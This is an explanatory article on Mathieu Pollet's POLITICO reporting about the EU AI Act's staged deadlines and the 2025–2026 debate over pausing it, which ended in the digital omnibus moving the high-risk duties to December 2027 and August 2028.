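# Mathieu Pollet's coverage of the EU AI Act's deadlines and the calls to delay the law

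## Mathieu Pollet and the AI Act's original timetable

Mathieu Pollet is a technology reporter at POLITICO Europe, a news outlet that covers EU politics and policy from Brussels. He writes about the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, among other subjects. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and companies have to obey each one only from its own start date. Whether the later stages should start on time became a long dispute in EU technology policy. In June 2025, Pollet and his colleague Pieter Haeck reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was open to postponing some of them.

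### Career and beat

On the social network Bluesky, Pollet follows his job title with four emojis that reflect his beat fairly well: a cloud, signal bars, a television and a satellite. Between late February and October 2025 he posted stories on why few Europeans have full 5G, why Wi-Fi on trains keeps failing, why Ukraine could not soon replace Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, and what Lithuania's ambassador to the EU said about Russian GPS jamming. He also followed the Huawei bribery investigation in the European Parliament and the start of the EU's media freedom law.

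Many of these stories touch on Europe's dependence on American technology. In June 2025 he posted a long piece on whether Donald Trump could cut Europe off from US digital services, and in October one on EU leaders' disagreements over how far to reduce that dependence. *EU capitals say deleting US tech is not realistic* (2026) followed in February. AI regulation is one of several subjects in these stories, and not the largest.

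Before POLITICO, he worked for Euractiv, which also specialises in EU affairs. In an early 2022 episode of Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief*, the hosts called him "our correspondent" and talked to him about France's digital plans for its presidency of the EU Council, where national governments negotiate laws. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, published several of his articles in the same period. CEPA's index of them, *Mathieu's Content*, lists pieces on French technology policy and on Marine Le Pen's hostility to Big Tech. He had moved to POLITICO by early 2025.

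### His reporting on the AI Act

This description of Pollet's AI Act stories relies on public posts and independent accounts that name him, not on POLITICO's own pages. Those sources attribute three pieces about the law to him.

Pollet wrote the earliest of these articles for Euractiv in 2022, when the Act was still a draft, and CEPA republished it as *Champions League Spurs Facial Recognition Debate*. Crowd trouble at that year's final in Paris had led the mayor of Nice to call for facial recognition at stadiums. Pollet reported the mayor's case and the doubts of privacy advocates, and noted that only 173 of the 2,470 alerts from a facial recognition system at the 2017 final in Wales proved justified. He explained that the Commission's draft would ban the police from using such systems live in public places, with some exceptions, and that members of the European Parliament were split between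 a complete ban and something softer. He expected this to be a key question in the final negotiations. The final law included a version of the Commission's ban.

The second piece is the June 2025 story on a possible delay, which he wrote with Haeck, a senior technology reporter at POLITICO. The third, from the autumn of 2026, is a story on the EU's continued push for international AI safety rules, which Uuk (2026) credits to Pollet and Haeck in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Uuk's newsletter also includes a POLITICO story by Haeck and Anne McElvoy on weak enforcement of the Act, so not all of POLITICO's coverage of the law is Pollet's. He may well have written more about it for subscribers.

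All three are news reports. Pollet sometimes gives his own opinion elsewhere. When the media freedom law took effect in August 2025, he posted that the EU would have to do more than legislate to undo years of political capture. His feed's only post on the AI Act delay is a repost of Haeck's announcement of their story, and the position it describes is the Commission's. The story is not evidence that he supported or opposed a delay.

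The story ran on POLITICO Pro, a subscription service. On the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page, POLITICO describes Pro as news for organisations that need to follow policy in real time, through daily newsletters, alerts and analysis. *POLITICO* (Tran, 2022), a profile on an EU skills platform, calls it a policy intelligence service for professionals. Its likely readers include lobbyists, lawyers, officials and compliance staff, for whom a change of date can matter as much as a change in the rules. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to have its risk management and documentation ready on the day the duties apply. To do that, it has to start many months earlier, hire people for the work and perhaps hold back a product. A one-year delay would affect all of those decisions, and when a delay is only something that might happen, the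 company has to choose between spending money too early and risking not being ready in time.

On 12 June 2025, six days after the story, lawyers at Covington warned on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that the timing of the Act's future obligations now appeared uncertain. They also used the European Parliament's calendar to work out how many days remained to change the nearest deadline.

### The original dates

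The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page divides into four levels. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the next level down, under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems, such as customer service chatbots, mainly carry a duty of transparency, meaning that people should know they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, is minimal risk and carries no new duties.

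The Act set different dates for two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. CV-sorting software is one example. The second group is systems that are, or are part of, products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Software that guides a surgical robot belongs here because the robot is a medical device.

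General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can be used for many tasks. They are not part of this scale, and the law has a separate chapter on them. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include that chapter. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026.

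The staging follows a count of months from entry into force, which lawyers had explained to clients in Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*: six months for the bans, 12 for general-purpose models, 24 for the law in general and 36 for some high-risk systems. The EU published the text on 12 July 2024 and it entered into force 20 days later, which gave these dates:

| Date | What was to happen | Example |
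|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | None |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty of AI literacy | Social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models | The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including transparency and Annex III high-risk systems | A customer service chatbot; CV-sorting software |
| 2 August 2027 | Annex I high-risk systems | AI in robot-assisted surgery |

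The AI literacy duty requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The 2026 amendment, known as the digital omnibus on AI, has since moved both deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

The order is sensible enough. The bans came first, and a company needs little preparation to stop doing something. High-risk duties require testing, paperwork and, in some cases, an outside assessment. Companies that make products under Annex I also have to fit these duties in with the checks their products already go through.

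The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later, so the first year was in effect a grace period. The power to fine took effect on schedule, as did the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission could demand this access from 2 August 2026 and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff for the job.

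### The documents that companies were waiting for

Much of the Act is general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the law has no test or number for what is appropriate. Lawmakers left such details to documents that others would write later: a code of practice for general-purpose models, guidelines from the Commission, and technical standards. They set a fixed date for each duty whether or not the documents were ready, so a late document left companies less time to use it. Most of the later argument about a delay goes back to this choice.

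**The code of practice** is a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, and companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive versions. Article 56(9) required it to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before those duties began to apply, but it missed that date. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* reported that the delay came amid heavy criticism, an intense lobbying campaign by the large technology companies, and complaints from NGOs about the lobbying. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, also described heated discussions around the text.

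The finished code came out on 10 July 2025. Euronews reported that day that the Commission was waiting for companies to sign it and that nobody knew how many would. Four days later, member states and the Commission still had to approve it formally. Providers had a little over three weeks with the final text instead of the three months set out in the law. The lost time mattered, but the code came out before the duties applied, and the largest providers had been able to follow the drafts.

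**The Commission's guidelines** explain how it interprets particular parts of the law. The Commission issued guidelines on banned practices and on general-purpose models in 2025, but those on high-risk systems took much longer. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells expected the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than the rules on banned practices or general-purpose models (*European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*).

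These guidelines explain how to determine whether a system is high-risk. Article 6 of the Act, quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, with a "comprehensive list of practical examples" of systems that are and are not high-risk. That would have given companies six months before the Annex III duties began. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management and documentation, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. A firm that misclassifies its system therefore either pays for compliance work it does not need or breaks the law without knowing it.

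The Commission missed the date. It said it was still working through months of feedback, according to a Euractiv report that Andrews cites in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. It planned to publish another draft by the end of February, with final adoption possible in March or April. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May, about eleven weeks before the original application date. The Commission opened a public consultation on them the same day, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

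That consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. On the original timetable, the Annex III duties would therefore have begun while the guidelines were still in draft. The guidelines are not binding law, but Secure Privacy advises that national authorities will start from the Commission's reading and that a company that departs from it needs to document its reasons.

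Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation as an adviser in the European Parliament, bluntly criticized the missed February deadline. She told Andrews that the guidelines were the one document whose date had been in the law from the start, and that their purpose was to give clarity. "You're not giving clarity," she said. Her complaint is hard to answer, because the Commission writes the guidelines itself and had known the deadline since 2024.

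**Harmonised standards** are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may prove compliance another way, so the duties could legally apply without any standards. In practice, proving compliance without standards costs more, and an authority may disagree with the company's method.

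In May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final law, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. That would have given companies at least fifteen months to apply the standards before August 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, the Commission revised its request in June 2025 to give them until August, and they missed that deadline too. By early 2026, Andrews reported, they were aiming for the end of that year.

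The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest were still in development at that point. If the original date had held, the high-risk duties would have applied to companies with Annex III systems two months before any harmonised standard was available.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed providers to the code of practice instead, although following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to see how the code worked first, and that companies could be without legal certainty until at least 2030.

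The Commission talked most openly about the delay to the standards. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in its technology department, told a parliamentary committee on 26 January 2026 that the standards "are not ready", and that this was why the Commission had asked for more time to produce standards, specifications or guidelines. The deadline for the Commission's own guidelines passed a week later.

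## The June 2025 report of a possible delay and the arguments for a pause

On 6 June 2025, the EU's digital ministers met in Luxembourg. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told them that a delay to "some parts of the AI Act" should stay possible in case the supporting documents for companies came late, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Pollet and Haeck published the news the same day. Haeck repeated Virkkunen's condition in a post about the story, which Pollet shared, writing that the Commission was open to delaying some of its AI rules if guidance or standards for companies were not ready in time.

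### The meeting in Luxembourg

On 2 June, Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a note to ministers on simplifying digital law. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) included, in a long table of ideas, postponing the dates of technology laws when "compliance tools like standards are not available", with the AI Act as an example. The name "stop-the-clock" comes from a similar measure the EU had already taken for companies' sustainability duties. Poland presented the idea as one that stakeholders had raised, for further analysis. Its main event for collecting such ideas was an April roundtable of industry associations and Commission officials.

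Poland went further in the meeting's public session, where its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a stop-the-clock, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted two more years for the parts of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Oscar López, supported simpler rules but not deregulation, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

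The ministers made no decision on the item, which was listed under "any other business". According to the minutes, the Council of the EU only "took note" of Poland's information. Virkkunen was wary of the discussion and told the ministers that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the rules.

On 26 May, before Pollet and Haeck's report, Luca Bertuzzi of MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, wrote in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application* (2025) that the Commission was considering a delay. The same day, a Commission spokesperson told a German outlet that "all options" were open, according to Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* noted that Euractiv later received much the same answer. Bertuzzi reported on the Polish note on 3 June in *Poland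 puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025), and published his own account of Virkkunen's remarks on 6 June in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (2025).

The responsible commissioner first spoke publicly of a possible delay on 6 June. PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) took her words from POLITICO, without naming the reporters, and treated them as confirmation of weeks of rumours. It also repeated what Standerski had told POLITICO on the sidelines, that a delay could be reasonable but that postponing enforcement for 12 months and doing nothing in the meantime "would be in vain".

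PYMNTS was less careful about which rules might be delayed. It opened by saying that parts of the Act now looked likely to miss "the August deadline", which in 2025 applied to the duties for general-purpose models. Five days after the meeting, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that the Commission's internal discussions had so far covered only the high-risk duties, which would not apply for more than a year.

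### Four meanings of "pause"

Politicians, companies and journalists used "pause" to mean at least four different things. The table sorts the main demands of 2025 by what each would have done.

| Kind of pause | Effect | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-the-clock | Moves the dates on which duties apply and leaves the duties as they are | Czechia (June); start-ups and investors (July); large European companies (July); Mario Draghi (September) |
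| Conditional delay | Moves the dates only if standards or guidance are missing | Poland, Germany and the trade group CCIA Europe (June); Denmark (October) |
| Grace period | Lets the duties apply on time, but nobody punishes breaches for a while | Poland, as a stopgap for general-purpose models (June); Sweden (July) |
| General moratorium | Halts a whole law, or all new rules in a field | The US government, for the AI Act; Denmark, for new digital rules (June) |

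Some of these demands fit their row only roughly. A conditional delay also moves dates, so in law it is a kind of stop-the-clock, but it is harder for companies to plan for. If lawmakers add two years, everyone knows the new date at once, whereas a date tied to standards depends on when a committee finishes its work. Standerski told Bertuzzi that he had heard objections to both approaches. Some people said a conditional date would never arrive, and others said a fixed delay of, say, six months would end with everyone in the same situation.

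Moving a date also takes a new law. Only the Commission can propose one, and Parliament and the national governments then have to agree. A grace period can be less formal. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, reminded Andrews of the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Data protection authorities gave companies some time to adjust instead of pursuing them immediately.

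The duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August, and the Commission did not plan to propose any amendment until the end of the year, so a stop-the-clock amendment could not arrive in time. Standerski suggested that the Commission might instead informally agree not to take governments to court for failing to implement the rules. It is unclear how much this would have helped the providers, because the Commission itself enforces their duties.

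"Moratorium" is the loosest of the terms. When Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, called for one in Luxembourg, she meant a halt to new digital rules, which would not have changed any date in the AI Act. The American request was broader. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments opposing the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the US government also sent a formal diplomatic request (a démarche) asking the Commission to pause the Act's implementation or at least address its flaws.

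### The case for a delay and the replies to it

Most supporters of a delay argued that companies could not know how to comply because the standards were missing, and that duties nobody could plan for should not apply yet.

Hardly anyone disputed that the standards were missing, but people disagreed about whether a delay would help. Standerski favoured a conditional delay but saw that it could give industry a reason to slow down its own work on the standards. Companies that help to write a standard could then postpone the law by finishing late. This worry is fair, but there were simpler explanations for the lateness in 2025. PYMNTS attributed it to the scope and complexity of the work, some of it in areas with no established practice. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that his boss and others had warned during the trilogue that the deadlines were too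 short.

The claim that companies cannot comply without standards is weaker, because the standards are voluntary. Stage Olsen made the claim in October, asking "if they can't comply, what's the point?" in an interview with Agence Europe that Stieffatre reported in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Roccia noted in *A view from Brussels*, a July 2025 overview of the debate, that many organisations were already setting up their own controls on AI because their business needed them. A bank can test its credit-scoring software for bias and record the results without waiting for a standard. Working without one adds cost and legal doubt, which probably hurt small companies with no legal department most. A better description of the problem is that companies cannot comply at a reasonable cost and with reasonable confidence.

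Even so, the duties should not necessarily wait, because a delay could hurt other people. If a faulty program rejects someone's job application in 2026, that person would lack the Act's protection for as long as the delay lasts. Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argued that a delay would help products that could harm consumers and put fundamental rights at risk for the benefit of large technology companies. A delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for staff and documentation, while competitors that did nothing get extra months to comply. That could make both groups less likely to prepare on time for the EU's next deadline.

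The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, held a roundtable on the Act in September and afterwards described the stop-the-clock debate as a "vicious circle", because member states might respond by putting off appointing the authorities that would enforce the law. The missing authorities could then become another reason for delay. Earlier that month, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, had already named slow progress in setting up those authorities as one reason the Commission was taking longer to decide on a pause.

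People on both sides could accept a short delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, thought one acceptable but feared that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. In the opinion piece *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben argued against suspending the Act but conceded that a few more months before the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". This carries some weight because Hallensleben chaired the CEN-CENELEC group responsible for the AI standards and knew how late they were. He and Zenner opposed a long suspension, particularly one that looked like a concession to Washington in trade talks.

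Some supporters instead wanted time to change the rules. Missing standards justify delaying the duties until the standards exist, but they don't justify changing the duties. Companies that consider the duties too heavy have to argue that separately, and a pause does not settle it. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, made a similar objection in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*. He thinks the Act is too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly, and that postponing it won't make it more flexible. He proposes that lawmakers collect data on the law's effects and revise it when, for example, compliance costs for small companies pass a set threshold.

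### The calls grow louder

On 25 June, the office of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, confirmed that he would raise a pause at that week's EU summit, Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reported. He was the first head of government to ask for one. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported that he had told the Swedish parliament it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards. By July he described his request as a "grace period" in a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, which MLex obtained in September and reported in *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

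CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, also addressed the summit. It wanted EU leaders to instruct the Commission to "pause and simplify" (CCIA Europe, 2025). The suspension would apply while standards were missing or late, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. Three weeks earlier, on the day of the Luxembourg meeting, the US Chamber of Commerce had backed Poland's idea in a post by Helzer and Torres (2025). The American technology industry therefore supported a delay early on, and others soon joined it.

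Around 1 July, dozens of European start-ups and investors published a letter. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, had begun drafting it after Kristersson spoke out, according to an article from the start-up news site Sifted that BeBeez republished. On 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative published "Stop the Clock", an open letter it had organised to von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. About 50 business leaders signed it, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral.

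They asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models, to give companies time to implement the rules and the EU time for "further simplification" of them. The request on general-purpose models came too late, because those duties were to begin 30 days later and the EU could hardly have passed an amendment by then.

### The Commission's refusals

Asked about the calls at a press briefing the next day, 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "there is no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), a short Reuters report, includes his statement and the legal dates he listed, and it reads like a final answer.

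The full exchange, in the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), leaves more open. Regnier said there was "very little we can do about it" because the deadlines were in a law that Parliament and the Council had adopted. That is correct for applying the existing law, but the Commission can always propose to change it, and Regnier himself mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year. He also said that the date from which companies would commit to the code of practice was open to discussion. The law already gave general-purpose models what was in effect a grace period, a first year without fines.

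A reporter then asked about Virkkunen's interview with POLITICO that week. According to the reporter, she had said that the standards would be ready the following month, that the Commission would then decide on a stop-the-clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter pointed out that nobody expected final standards before the summer of 2026. Regnier confirmed what Virkkunen had said and added that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". If companies needed a year with the final standards, and these would not exist until summer 2026, the high-risk duties could not sensibly begin that August, so Virkkunen's own reasoning already pointed to a delay.

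Other outlets also noticed that a delay remained possible. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a law firm's account of the POLITICO interview, the Commission would decide on the high-risk rules by the end of August. The headline of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* limited the refusal to a "generalised" grace period "at this stage".

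On 29 August, the Commission was still promising a decision on postponing the AI Act "very, very soon", Bertuzzi reported in *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'* (2025). Within a week, the date had slipped again. Trade pressure was also growing, as Donald Trump had threatened in August to impose tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies.

On 16 September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on the EU's competitiveness a year earlier, proposed pausing the high-risk stage of the AI Act. Many summaries had him calling for a pause of the whole Act. In his speech, published in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025), he said the first rules had taken effect "without major complications" and the code of practice had made responsibilities clearer. He wanted to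 pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He set no end date, and it would be difficult to learn the drawbacks of the high-risk rules while nobody had to follow them.

Six days later Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium on the AI Act" was not on the table. Kroet (2025) reported this as a rejection of the stop-the-clock in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. But hardly anyone in Europe had asked for an overall moratorium, and most of those seeking a delay wanted to move particular dates. According to IAPP, when Volman was asked whether he was also ruling out a partial pause, he replied only that the Commission wanted the rules to work in practice. His statements were consistent with a POLITICO report from about the same time that the Commission was considering a pause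 of six or 12 months in enforcing the high-risk rules.

On 23 September, Virkkunen said she preferred to keep the original timetable, but that the standards had to be ready in time, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). She had set the same condition in June, but with more emphasis on a possible delay. Bertuzzi added that the Commission was considering whether to propose a stop-the-clock in November or December.

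Denmark, which had meanwhile taken over the Council presidency from Poland, asked the other governments in a note dated the same day whether the late standards justified a pause. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported that they did not agree. Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal were among those in favour of pausing parts of the law. On 10 October, Denmark's Stage Olsen defended a stop-the-clock for the high-risk duties, arguing that the EU was to blame for the missing standards. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she said. Stieffatre's report on the interview still described Virkkunen as little inclined to reopen the issue, but the Commission proposed a delay less than six weeks later.

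## How the digital omnibus changed the dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the kind of delay that its spokesperson had denied in July. The proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was part of a larger package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council rewrote parts of it, and it became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

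### The Commission's proposal

Under the bill, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support for complying. They would begin six months after that decision for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for AI in Annex I products. Even without a decision, they would begin by 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I at the latest. These final dates addressed a worry Poland's Standerski had heard, that a date tied to standards might never arrive.

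The condition could be met without finished standards. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, or Commission guidelines could also count as support. The Commission could therefore have started the countdown based on its own guidelines, and a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice of the exact date.

The bill also included changes unrelated to dates. The AI literacy duty would pass from companies to the Commission and national governments, which would only have to encourage companies to train their staff. "Small mid-caps", companies too large for the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, such as simpler technical documentation and lower limits on fines. Companies would no longer have to register a system used in an Annex III area if they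 concluded it was not high-risk.

The AI Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their developer's own general-purpose model, except for AI in Annex I products. It would also supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

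By the Commission's own figures, the bill did much more than postpone deadlines. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports estimated savings for companies of up to €429.5 million a year. The change to AI literacy accounted for €222.75 million of that, more than the new timetable for high-risk systems, which would save between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission nevertheless did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description is hard to reconcile with savings on this scale, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the changes went far beyond targeted amendments.

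Parliament and the Council kept most of the bill but restored some of what the Commission had cut. The right-hand column below gives the outcome in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III high-risk duties | Six months after confirmation, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
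| Annex I high-risk duties | 12 months after confirmation, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Registration of systems that a company considers not high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with less information to submit |
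| Small mid-caps | Simpler documentation, lower limits on fines | Much the same |

In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities had opposed the changes to AI literacy and registration, and they got part of what they wanted on both points.

### Why the dates became fixed

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Both preferred fixed dates, mainly for legal certainty. Two days after the Commission published its bill, which was meant to simplify the law, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) had already warned that the uncertain timing could make things more complex.

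Business groups disagreed over whether to fix the deadlines. CCIA Europe, which in June 2025 had wanted a suspension until standards were available, now asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and got them. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards and guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Small firms had the most to gain from the link, but the lack of a fixed date would also have made it harder for them to plan.

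Lawmakers in effect adopted the Commission's last-resort dates as the fixed dates. Companies get the longest delay the proposal allowed even if the standards arrive early, but no further delay if they arrive late. Under the regulation's preamble, the Commission should have the supporting documents in place "in due time", but the duties will start even if it does not.

### The dispute over machinery and medical devices

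The dates were easier to agree on than Annex I, the list of product safety laws. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but they disagreed over the annex, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. Separate EU laws already require makers of machines, medical devices, lifts and toys to prove that their products are safe. In a joint letter of 12 March, several business organisations warned that the AI Act would add overlapping and possibly conflicting duties, and asked lawmakers to put any AI requirements into those product laws instead. The standing committee of Europe's doctors, by contrast, cautioned that revisions of laws such as the one on medical devices could leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect.

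The machinery amendment arrived at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an account from a German body that deals with workplace safety and standards. With less than three months left before the August deadline, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. They treated the two kinds of product differently:

- **Machinery** leaves the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write matching safety requirements for AI into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
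- **Medical devices** stay under the Act, as do toys and lifts. Where the product's own law already protects people at least as well, the Commission can switch off the overlapping requirement in the AI Act. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Software that guides a surgical robot therefore still has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028, except any that the Commission finds to be duplicates. A factory robot's safety system will have to meet requirements that have not been written yet.

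*EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026), a critical German report, described a deal with weaker and much later duties for industry, but also a new ban on AI applications that create sexualised deepfakes. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Systems that can produce such images but were not built for it are banned only if the provider has failed to take reasonable safety measures.

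After that the bill moved quickly. National ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's press release. The Council of the EU formally approved it on 29 June at a meeting of employment, social policy and health ministers in Luxembourg, its voting record shows. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

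### What the change means for a CV-screening tool

Under the original law, a company selling software that screens job applications, which is an Annex III use, had to comply by 2 August 2026.

If the Commission's proposal had passed unchanged and the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards were ready, the company's duties would have begun six months later, on 1 June 2027, a delay of ten months. That confirmation date would have been optimistic, since *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm MoFo, noted that the full set of standards might not exist before December 2026.

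Under the final text they begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The company has six months more than in the imagined case and has known the date since the summer of 2026. Only another amendment could change that date.

For an Annex I product such as the surgical robot, the three corresponding dates would be 2 August 2027, 1 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The final delay for such a product is one year.

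The company may not have to comply in December 2027 either. High-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule was already in the AI Act, but the omnibus moved its cut-off to match the new dates. The preamble now includes an explanation that the rule applies to a whole "type and model" of system. If the company sells one copy of its screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers in 2028 and later without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption, which lawmakers call a "grace period", has no end date for systems sold to private employers, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

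The exemption's practical value depends on what counts as a significant change. Few companies leave their software untouched for years, and a vendor that replaces the model behind its tool may well lose the exemption. Still, the rule gives companies an incentive to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible, which is odd for a safety law.

### What began on time

The Act's transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026, with one transition period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, but those whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to do so. Systems launched after 2 August must mark their output from the start.

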